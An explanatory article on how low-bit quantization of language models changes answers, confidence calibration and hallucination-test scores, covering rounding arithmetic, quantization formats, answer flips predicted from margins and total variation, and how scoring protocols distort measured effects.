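# Truthfulness, calibration and hallucination in low-bit quantized language models

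## What quantization does, and what truthfulness, calibration and hallucination mean

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities from the text using its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every question. At each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers derived from the text, called activations, by these matrices and passes the result on. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, compute the probability of a longer answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities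 of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore has a probability of 0.36.

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each weight, which is called its full precision. Quantization stores the same weights in fewer bits, mainly to save memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 140 GB, and at 4 bits it takes about 35 GB (Lee, Park and colleagues, *Exploring the Trade-Offs*). Most consumer graphics cards have only 8 to 24 GB (Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues, 2024, *PV-Tuning*), which explains the interest in going down to 2 bits or less.

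People also quantize models to make them faster. A computer has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token it generates. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that this fetching limits generation speed on a desktop graphics card more than the arithmetic does. Their 4-bit copies ran on average 3.2 to 3.3 times as fast as a common 16-bit implementation, though part of that gain came from their own inference software.

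The price is that the smaller copy has slightly different weights, and therefore computes slightly different probabilities.

### Rounding a weight

The simplest quantizer finds the largest absolute value in a group of weights and divides the range from zero to that value into equal steps. It stores each weight as a whole number of steps, rounded to the nearest, and stores the step size, called the scale, once for the whole group. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) maps the largest value to 127 when rounding to 8 bits. Four bits give only 16 codes, so the same rule maps the largest value to 7.

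If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055, at 8 bits.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Value restored | Error | 8-bit code | Value restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 127 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 56 | 0.3087 | 0.0013 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −22 | −0.1213 | 0.0013 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 7 | 0.0386 | 0.0014 |

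The error cannot exceed half a step, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and under 0.003 at 8 bits. Small weights have the largest relative errors. At 4 bits the weight of 0.04 rounds to zero, so the input it multiplies no longer has any effect through it. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the variance of the errors, which is Δ²/12 if they spread evenly over a step of size Δ. One more bit roughly halves the step, so it cuts the variance to about a quarter. The approximation fails where a few weights are far larger than the rest.

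Such outliers matter because the largest weight sets the step for its whole group. If the 0.70 in the example were 2.1, the step would be 0.3 and the weight of −0.12 would also round to zero. Quantizers therefore work on small groups, often of 32, 64 or 128 weights, each with its own scale. Storing these scales means that a "4-bit" copy usually takes up slightly more than 4 bits per weight. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) calculate in *QLoRA* that a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which they reduce to 0.127 bits by quantizing the scales themselves.

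The bit width alone also doesn't determine the restored numbers. At 4 bits, Lin and colleagues' formula for AWQ divides the largest weight by 8, while the example divides by 7. Dividing by 8 makes the step 0.0875, so 0.31 is restored as 0.35.

### Methods and formats

Rounding every weight to its nearest level treats all weights as equally important. Most of the better methods are instead designed to preserve a layer's output. They run a small sample of text through the model, record the inputs X to a layer with original weight matrix W, and choose rounded weights Ŵ that keep the difference between WX and ŴX small.

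**GPTQ** rounds a layer's weights in turn, and after each rounding it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error. If two inputs always have the same value, rounding one input's weight from 0.31 to 0.30 leaves the layer's output unchanged as long as the other's weight increases by 0.01. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) quantized models of about 175 billion parameters in roughly four hours on one graphics processor, and the 3-bit and 4-bit versions predicted text almost as well as the originals.

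**AWQ** protects the small share of weights that multiply the largest activations. Before rounding, it multiplies those weights by a factor and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error. Doubling the 0.04 in the example gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1 and comes back as 0.05, an error of 0.01 instead of 0.04 with plain rounding. Lin and colleagues tested the choice of weights on the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model at 3 bits. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations at 16 bits lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 23.5 to 11.4, close to the original model's 10.9, while keeping randomly chosen channels at 16 bits gave no improvement.

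**LLM.int8()**, the 8-bit format of the bitsandbytes library, rounds the activations along with the weights. In large models, a few positions in the activations have values up to 20 times as large as those elsewhere, and Dettmers and colleagues keep these positions, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits. When they instead rounded every position to 8 bits in the simplest way, a 13-billion-parameter model predicted text worse than a 6.7-billion-parameter one.

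**NF4**, the same library's 4-bit format, spaces its 16 levels unevenly. Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so NF4 places the levels so that each should receive about the same number of weights. The levels are therefore close together near zero and further apart towards the ends. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits each time it multiplies with them.

**AQLM** compresses weights in groups instead of rounding each one separately. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) splits each row of a weight matrix into short groups and represents each group as the sum of a few entries from learned codebooks. The file stores the codebooks and the indices of the chosen entries. With groups of eight weights and two codebooks of 256 entries, each group takes two 8-bit indices, which is 2 bits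 per weight before counting the codebooks. In the names of published models, "2x8" means two 8-bit codebooks and "1x16" means one 16-bit codebook. **PV-tuning** (Malinovskii and colleagues) trains the compressed model further. AQLM's own fine-tuning adjusts only the codebook entries, while PV-tuning also lets each group switch to different entries. Its training objective can be the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved.

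**GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The digit after the Q in a name such as Q8_0 or Q4_K_M is the approximate number of bits per weight. The older formats (Q4_0, Q8_0) store one scale for each block of 32 weights. The K formats group 256 weights into a super-block with several scales, which are also quantized. The suffixes S, M and L mark small, medium and large variants. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight and Q5_K_M at about 5.5. The llama.cpp community designed these formats in discussion threads and code changes, and according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), nobody ever set out the reasoning behind the K formats.

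| Method or format | Usual bits per weight | Rounds activations? | Uses sample text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 3 or 4, sometimes 8 | No | Yes |
| AWQ | 3 or 4 | No | Yes |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | Yes, except outlier positions | No |
| NF4 | 4 | No | No |
| AQLM, with or without PV-tuning | About 2 | No | Yes |
| GGUF formats | 2 to 8 | Briefly, inside some operations | Not in the basic conversion |

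Two more 8-bit methods, SmoothQuant and FP8, round activations as well as weights in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. An LLM.int8() copy and an NF4 copy differ in both bit width and the handling of activations, so the whole difference in their results cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Papers on quantization call the sample text "calibration data" or "the calibration set", though "sample text" is clearer. When Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ may overfit the calibration set, they mean that its rounding may suit the sample too closely and work poorly on other kinds of text. This use of "calibration" is unrelated to the calibration of a model's confidence, but both senses can appear in one study. Proskurina and colleagues used 128 random sequences of web text to guide GPTQ's rounding, then measured the quantized copies' calibration error, which is how far their confidence differed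 from their accuracy.

### Truthfulness and hallucination

A model is truthful when what it states or chooses agrees with the facts. It can give a false answer because it lacks the fact, for instance when it names the wrong capital for a small country. It can also give a false answer because people often write that answer, which is called an imitative falsehood. The difference matters for quantization because rounding might plausibly erase a rarely mentioned fact, but there is no obvious reason why it would erase a popular misconception that appears many times in the training text.

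*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard test for imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Each question, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", comes with a set of true answers and a set of false ones. The model either chooses among them or writes its own answer, and there are several scoring measures for the two formats. The best model in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Those models date from 2021 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The trend with size still helps explain why results on this test can differ from results on others, because a model that has learned its training text more thoroughly has also learned the misconceptions in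 it.

Hallucination is generated content that is false or that the supplied source does not support. Lack of support matters in tasks such as summarizing, where the model should add nothing to the document it is given. HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, gives the model a question with a background passage, a conversation, or a document to summarize, along with a response that may contain invented material. The model must judge whether it does, so the score measures how well the model detects hallucinations rather than how often it produces them.

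Papers do not consistently distinguish these terms. Lee and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as "hallucination detection", although in their experiments the model only assigns probabilities to ready-made answers and does not write its own. A fall in that score is evidence about truthfulness, but it is little evidence of how often the quantized model would make up a source or a date in a long reply.

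### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is either a probability that the model computes for its answer, like the product of token probabilities above, or a figure that it writes when a user asks how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is a separate property, which measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often report it as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

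The question about knuckles can illustrate each failure separately. Research has not found that cracking them causes arthritis, so "nothing in particular" is a fair answer.

- A model that answers "your fingers grow longer" is untruthful, but hardly anybody believes this, so it has not imitated a common error.
- "You will get arthritis" is an imitative falsehood, since the model has repeated what many people write.
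- Suppose the user supplies a short passage saying only that the habit does not cause arthritis, and asks for a summary. If the model adds that the popping sound comes from gas in the joint fluid, it has said something true and has still hallucinated, because the passage does not contain it.
- Suppose the model chooses "nothing in particular" with 99% confidence. Nothing is wrong with that answer taken singly, and miscalibration only shows up over many questions. If the model is 99% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, it is badly overconfident.
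- Now let the model be 70% confident on all 100 questions and again get 70 right. Its calibration is perfect and its discrimination is nil: the correct answer about knuckles carries the same confidence as the 30 wrong answers, and the user has no means of telling which ones to check.

The reverse of the last case also occurs. If a model gives 95% confidence to each of its 70 right answers and 90% to each of its 30 wrong ones, its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, but its discrimination is perfect. A user who rejected every answer below 93% would catch every error. Accuracy is 70% in all these 100-question cases, so a quantized copy can match the original's accuracy and still be less safe to rely on. The copy may even reach the same total by getting different questions right, since some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

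## How rounding a weight changes an answer

A rounding error shifts the activations in each layer and then the scores that the last layer computes for the possible answers. Sometimes a different answer then gets the highest score.

### From the weights to the scores

The four weights in the rounding table illustrate the first stage. Suppose a layer multiplies them by activations of 1, 2, −1 and 3 and adds up the products. The original weights give 1.56 and the 4-bit copy gives 1.40. Most of the 0.16 difference comes from the smallest weight, which was rounded to zero and is multiplied by the largest activation. If the activations are 1, 2, 1 and −3 instead, the original weights give 1.08 and the 4-bit copy gives 1.20. The rounding errors are fixed after quantization, but the activations depend on the text, so the same errors can raise one result and lower another.

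The next layer multiplies these shifted activations by its own rounded weights. Across layers, some errors cancel and others add up. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the error in each logit combines the errors from all the layers before it.

Texts that produce large errors under one quantization method usually produce large errors under others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors on the same web texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Chang and colleagues also found that the size of the activations the original model passes from layer to layer indicates which texts will have large errors.

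### From the scores to the choice

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If there are two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, called the margin. An option that leads by a margin m has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−m).

Suppose rounding lowers the logit of the right answer by 0.10 and raises that of the wrong answer by 0.05. The right answer's margin over the wrong one then falls by 0.15.

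| Original margin | Probability of the right answer | Margin after the shift | Probability after the shift | Does the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | −0.05 | 0.488 | Yes, to the wrong answer |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.85 | 0.701 | No |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2.85 | 0.945 | No |

Rounding is therefore most likely to change the answers the model is uncertain about. The probabilities of those answers also move further. The same shift lowers the probability in the first row by about 0.037 and the one in the last row by only 0.007. Proskurina and colleagues similarly found that 4-bit copies lost the most confidence where the original model had little.

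With more than two options, whether the choice changes still usually depends on the margin between the best two, although a third option occasionally overtakes both. The same arithmetic applies whether the top answer is true or false, so a model that scores a false answer highest by a margin of 3 will still score it highest after this shift.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

The same shift can correct an answer. If the original model prefers a wrong answer by a margin of 0.1, a shift of 0.15 towards the right one reverses the order. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called changes in either direction "flips" and showed that accuracy can stay stable despite many of them. Researchers had already counted disagreements between older, smaller models and their compressed copies, but Dutta and colleagues believed they were the first to identify the phenomenon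 in compressed large language models.

"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies made by six quantization schemes. For most combinations of scheme, test and model, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original, but individual answers still flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With the bitsandbytes library's 4-bit format, 8 to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and 3 to 6% flipped on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. Only GPTQ at 8 bits caused a negligible number of flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the MMLU figures by 43%.

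Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between the two kinds of flip by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its best and second-best options. Flips would otherwise tend to lower accuracy, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and on a four-option question only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is right. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. Across the five models and five quantized formats in this comparison, wrong answers changed about 1.5 to 4.9 times as often as right ones. Wrong answers that change also become right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally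 likely.

Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, the copy would lose 30 right answers and change 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by less than half a point, even though 83 answers would have changed. If only a third became right, it would fall by 1.2 points. How closely the gains offset the losses therefore depends on how often the runner-up is the right answer.

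*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) gives a formula for the change in accuracy. If F of N answers flip and a share f of those flips are corrections, accuracy changes by F(2f − 1)/N. When f is one half, accuracy stays the same, however large F is.

Whether flips matter depends on how the model is used. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies on MT-Bench, a conversation test, out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.43 at 16 bits and 7.02 in the 4-bit bitsandbytes format. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 6.52 to 6.81, an increase they attributed to noise in the grading. They call flips only a warning that the quantized model behaves differently, which may or may not show up as worse replies.

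### Predicting flips from the original model's margins

If flips happen near ties, the original model's margins should show in advance which answers are most at risk of changing. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested this on two models that choose from a fixed list of options. For the main one, Clef-flash, the original gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. These questions contained all the flips of the Q8_0 copy, 90% of those of the Q4_K_M copy and 86% of those of a copy in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4. Flips were rare at high confidence, but the NVFP4 copy still changed the answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

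The shifts caused by rounding are fixed for a given copy and question, but across many questions they look like random noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats them as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the chance that an answer with margin m flips is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.15, the chance is 25% at a margin of 0.1, about 2% at 0.3, and practically zero at 3. The study tested the formula on reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the scores. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The formula predicted too many flips in every combination, so it works better as an upper estimate than as an exact forecast.

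The formula also suggests that answers are more likely to flip at lower bit widths. *QuantiBias* (2026) gives a similar account, linking the noise in a model's choices to the size of the rounding step. If σ doubles along with the step each time a bit is removed, the chance that an answer with a margin of 0.3 flips rises from 2% to 16% with one bit fewer and 31% with two bits fewer.

Besides adding random noise, rounding might make margins smaller on average, as Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports their finding that the new margin is roughly c × m + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below one, and that fitting this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. A positive margin times a positive c stays positive, so flips have to come from the offset b or from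 the scatter around the line. With c = 0.9 and b = −0.15, for example, a margin of 0.1 becomes −0.06, while a margin of 3 becomes 2.55.

*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the idea on a 421-million-parameter model that picks from a list of options, and found a different line. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 at every bit width, so quantization barely scaled the margins down. The offset changed, and the scatter changed most. The study fitted the line on half of 1,494 questions and predicted the flips on the other half.

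| Bits per weight | Offset | Scatter (standard deviation) | Observed flips | Predicted flips | AUROC of the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| 6 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 0.97 |
| 4 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| 3 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% | 0.78 |

The AUROC here measures how well a small margin in the original model identifies the questions whose answers flipped. It falls with bit width because larger noise also flips answers that were not close. At 3 bits, the original model's margins are still useful for estimating how many answers will flip, but much less useful for predicting which ones.

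Results from other studies differ on whether margins shrink. *HiFA4* (2026) found smaller margins on TruthfulQA even among questions that the original and quantized versions all answered correctly, but it used 4-bit arithmetic in part of the model's computation rather than rounding stored weights. Beatriz Almeida Felicio's study of next-token choices found that compression narrowed the margin about as often as it widened it when the top two tokens were close. Whether margins shrink may depend on the model and on which numbers the method rounds.

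The kind of question matters as much as the bit width. In the *Sirius-Tiamat* tests, 4% of the questions resembling the model's training data had margins below one, compared with 59% of questions from public benchmarks, which were very hard for the model. The 4-bit copy chose a different answer on 5.5% of the 1,494 questions in the table, and on 11.0% once the study added 800 benchmark questions. The flip rate on an easy test is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a difficult one.

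Margins also help explain which answer replaces the original one. A small shift promotes the option that was already second, so the new error is usually one the original model was already likely to make. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this pattern in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The quantized agents' failures had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the originals, and only 0.18% were new.

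### Predicting flips from total variation distance

Measuring the damage to a particular quantized copy requires comparing its probabilities with the original model's, because margins depend only on the original. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others. In the two-option example, the probabilities went from 0.525 and 0.475 to 0.488 and 0.512, so the distance is about 0.037. For the answer with a margin of 3, it is 0.007.

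Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured total variation distance on 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, which sets some weights to zero. She gave each copy and its original the same preceding text at every position and checked whether their most probable next tokens matched. The share of positions where they differed, divided by the average distance, had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average distance of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of the top tokens have changed.

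A short calculation shows why the ratio is near one. Suppose only two options compete, and rounding shifts every margin by a small amount d, half the time towards a tie and half the time away from it. Suppose also that questions are spread evenly across margins near zero, with a share k per unit of margin. A question flips if its margin is below d and the shift is towards the tie, so the flip rate is k × d / 2. The favourite's probability p changes with the margin at a rate of p(1 − p), so the distance on a single question is about p(1 − p) × d. Integrated over all margins from zero upwards, p(1 − p) is exactly one half, so the average distance is also k × d / 2.

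Neither assumption holds in real models. Small margins are more common than large ones, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability. Almeida Felicio found that the effects of these two departures on the ratio largely offset each other.

KL divergence, the more common measure of distance, grows with the square of the shift, and a few badly affected tokens can dominate its average. Within one model and one body of text, it still ranked the copies almost perfectly. Across models and texts, it was smaller for the copy with more changed tokens in about 11% of comparisons, compared with about 1% for total variation.

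The near-equality between flips and total variation doesn't always hold. In a later test on three new models, the median ratio of flips to total variation fell to 0.91 for one on computer code. *Sirius-Tiamat* found a median of 0.92 on questions like those its model had trained on but 1.83 on the public benchmarks, where the model was least sure, so total variation understated the flips there by almost half. Total variation also doesn't show how a changed token affects accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that had nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems, and found that one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

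### The break at low bit widths

Damage grows unevenly as the number of bits falls. The rule that maps the largest weight to 7 at 4 bits maps it to 1 at 2 bits. The four weights in the rounding table then become 0.70, 0, 0 and 0, and the first sum in the earlier example comes out as 0.70 instead of 1.56. When Almeida Felicio used rounding this simple to reduce whole models to 2 bits, 94 to 100% of the top tokens changed, so usable 2-bit copies need more elaborate methods.

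In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (July 2026), Rababah, Qamar and colleagues looked for the break in the GGUF formats. They converted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters into eight formats, from Q8_0 to Q2_K. They ran each copy on three multiple-choice tests, measured its perplexity and compared its weights with the original's. For two of the models, the table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions.

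| Format | Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 10.23 | 62.8% | 8.12 | 64.2% |
| Q4_K | 10.50 | 62.0% | 8.35 | 64.5% |
| Q3_K | 11.44 | 60.4% | 8.98 | 64.6% |
| Q2_K | 16.95 | 54.2% | 12.56 | 62.8% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces performance very little, and the large drop comes between 3 bits and 2. The smaller model degrades more, and perplexity changes more than accuracy.

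The comparison with the full-precision originals is less reliable. ARC accuracy falls from 81.1% to 64.2% between the original Llama 3.1 8B and its Q8_0 copy, but rises from 59.4% to 69.9% for Vicuna 7B. From 8 bits down to 4, each model's accuracy varies by at most 1.3 points. Rounding is unlikely to have caused the larger initial changes, because 8-bit steps are about 18 times finer than 4-bit steps and should do far less damage. A difference in software or scoring between the originals and the copies is a more plausible cause.

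Rababah and colleagues report a headline flip rate of 31.8% for the Q6_K copy of Mistral 7B on the ARC questions. They subtracted from 100% the 68.2% of questions that both the original and the copy answered correctly, so their figure includes questions that both got wrong. The original was right on 80.8% and the copy on 71.0%, so 12.6% of answers changed from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a flip rate of 15.4%. Even that probably overestimates the effect of rounding, given the unexplained gap between the originals and the 8-bit copies.

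The study also compared how much different weight matrices change. In each layer, the attention mechanism uses a query matrix and a key matrix to work out which earlier tokens matter to the current one, and a value matrix and an output matrix to carry over what those tokens contribute. At 3 and 2 bits, the query and key weights moved furthest from their original distribution, while the value and output weights stayed close to theirs until 2 bits.

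This finding concerns weights, and its link to answers is weak. The query and key weights looked most distorted at Q3_K, where accuracy had barely moved, and less distorted at Q2_K, where it fell. GGUF files can store different matrices at different bit widths, which might explain part of the contrast. *ThinkBit* (2026) tests the link more directly. Its compression method normally keeps every query and key matrix at 2 bits or more. Without that rule, the method cut 15 of the 28 query matrices and 3 of the 28 key matrices in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to three possible values per weight and used the saved bits elsewhere. Keeping the rule improved the score on 500 mathematics problems by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

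## How the way a test is scored changes the measured effect

The unexplained gap between Rababah and colleagues' 16-bit originals and 8-bit copies probably came from the testing rather than from rounding. This can happen in any comparison, because a benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the model. The setup includes the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking an answer, the way the software groups the questions, and any program that judges free text.

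*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) expresses the measured change as the true change plus the change in the instrument's error between the two bit widths. An error that is the same at both bit widths cancels out, but if the error changes with quantization, a study will report that change as an effect of quantization.

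### Errors that change with the bit width

Suppose a program counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. Its sensitivity s is the share of real refusals that it recognizes, and its specificity c is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out of the count. If the true refusal rate is π, the measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

The second term counts replies that the program mistakes for refusals. With f for the full-precision original and q for the quantized copy, the measured change is

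m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

The first part is the true change multiplied by s_f + c_f − 1. This factor is at most one and is positive for any instrument that does better than chance, so it can shrink a change but not reverse it. The other two parts are zero unless the sensitivity or the specificity differs between the original and the copy. In these made-up cases, the specificity is always 90%.

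| True refusal rate, original and copy | Sensitivity, original and copy | Measured rate, original and copy | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 52%, 45% | −10 points | −7 points |
| 60%, 60% | 80%, 70% | 52%, 46% | 0 | −6 points |
| 60%, 63% | 80%, 70% | 52%, 47.8% | +3 points | −4.2 points |

A quantized model can refuse more requests than the original while the scoring program counts fewer refusals, because the quantized model words more of its refusals in ways the program doesn't recognize.

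### The design of the study

Abbas and colleagues looked for this kind of error in eight instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. The models come from five families and have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model at 16 bits, in LLM.int8() and in NF4, gave all three versions the same questions, and tested whether the answers differed question by question. They then kept the models and questions fixed and varied one measurement choice at a time: how to score multiple-choice questions, batch the inputs, detect refusals, and summarize calibration. The two largest apparent losses in calibration turned out to be shifts in how often a model answered "yes".

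Models this small often score near chance, and they phrase refusals in ways that detection programs were not designed to recognize. They are therefore useful for finding measurement errors, but a poor basis for estimating how common those errors are elsewhere.

The hallucination test uses 2,000 question-answering items from HaluEval. The model chooses between a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the benchmark's usual form, the model judges a single response.

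### Cloze and lettered scoring

Under cloze scoring, the software appends each answer to the question separately and computes the probability of the answer's text. The options never appear together in the prompt, so their order cannot matter. Under lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the software takes the letter with the highest probability after the word "Answer:". In an example from *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), the correct candidate is "bottlenose dolphin" under cloze scoring and "(B)" under lettered scoring. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two formats across 22 models, calls lettered scoring "symbol-based".

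Cloze scoring also needs a rule for comparing answers of different lengths. The simplest rule sums the tokens' log-probabilities, which favours short answers because each extra token lowers the total. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this advantage but can favour long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict.

Suppose the correct answer has two tokens and a total log-probability of −2.0, while the hallucinated one has six tokens and a total of −4.8. The correct answer scores higher by sum, but the hallucinated one scores higher by mean, at −0.8 per token against −1.0. Now suppose that rounding lowers the log-probability of each token in the hallucinated answer by 0.25 and leaves the correct answer unchanged. The hallucinated answer's mean falls to −1.05, so the correct answer now scores higher by both measures. Accuracy therefore rises under mean scoring without the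 model having learned anything, and stays the same under sum scoring.

Abbas and colleagues used a third cloze rule, PMI, which subtracts the answer's log-probability given only the prompt "Answer:". This discounts answers that are likely whatever the question is.

The result for SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the eight models, depended on the scoring rule. The table shows how its accuracy on the HaluEval items changed from 16 bits to NF4.

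| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, mean per token | +9.8 points | Yes |
| Cloze, sum | +0.8 points | No |
| Lettered, correct answer first | −13.6 points | Yes |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 points | Yes |

Every row comes from the same model, questions and weights, but a study using only the mean rule would report that 4-bit quantization makes the model much better at rejecting hallucinated answers, and one using only lettered scoring would report the opposite.

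Abbas and colleagues used the mean rule in their first evaluation, and most of its findings did not hold up. When they rescored the items, ten changes in accuracy were significant under the mean rule, but only one, a 3.9-point loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the easier half of the ARC science questions, was also significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules. None of the six significant 4-bit effects on HaluEval passed that check.

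### Position preference

Some of the small models answer lettered questions mostly by position. The correct answer always comes first in HaluEval's released order, and SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order at 16 bits. When Abbas and colleagues reversed the options, it scored 0.5%. TinyLlama-1.1B tends to pick the second option, and it scored 18.8% in the released order and 80.2% in the reversed order. Both models average within a point of 50% across the two orders, so their lettered scores contain almost no information about what they know. On the ARC questions, however, four of the eight models did better with letters than with cloze scoring. The lettered format therefore measures a mixture of knowledge and position preference that differs between models.

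Quantization can change how often a model chooses the first option. Abbas and colleagues calculated this rate for each model, combining results from both orders of the options so that a preference for a particular answer would cancel out. NF4 changed the rate significantly in all eight models, raising it in five and lowering it in three, by up to 11 percentage points. LLM.int8() changed it in three models, always downward. Some shifts on single tests were far larger. On the ARC questions, SmolLM2-360M chose the first option 59.5 points more often at 4 bits than at 16.

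The same arithmetic splits SmolLM2-1.7B's 13.6-point loss into two parts. If the 7.3-point figure is the plain average of the losses in the two orders, accuracy in the reversed order fell by only about 1 point. The copy must then have chosen the first option about 6.3 points less often, which lowers accuracy when the correct answer comes first and raises it when the correct answer comes last. The remaining 7.3 points do not depend on the order.

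Position preference doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the protocols. Abbas and colleagues estimated effects with both cloze and lettered scoring for eight models, two quantized formats and four sets of questions. Across the 64 pairs of estimates, the correlation was 0.10. Noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if both protocols measured the same thing, so they estimated a ceiling from the reliability of each protocol. They split the questions into random halves 1,000 times and compared the effects in the two halves, which gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. The expected ceiling is the square root of the product of these reliabilities, about 0.77.

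Of the 18 effects that were significant under at least one protocol, only three were significant in the same direction under both. Another three were significant under both but in opposite directions.

Abbas and colleagues then rescored the questions in every cyclic order, so that each option appeared once in each position. The correlation with the cloze estimates rose only to 0.13. Lettered scoring also differs from cloze scoring in that the model sees all the options before answering and has to match a letter to a text. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* separates these two differences with an intermediate protocol that displays the labelled options but still scores their text. Abbas and colleagues did not include such a protocol, so the source of the remaining disagreement is unclear.

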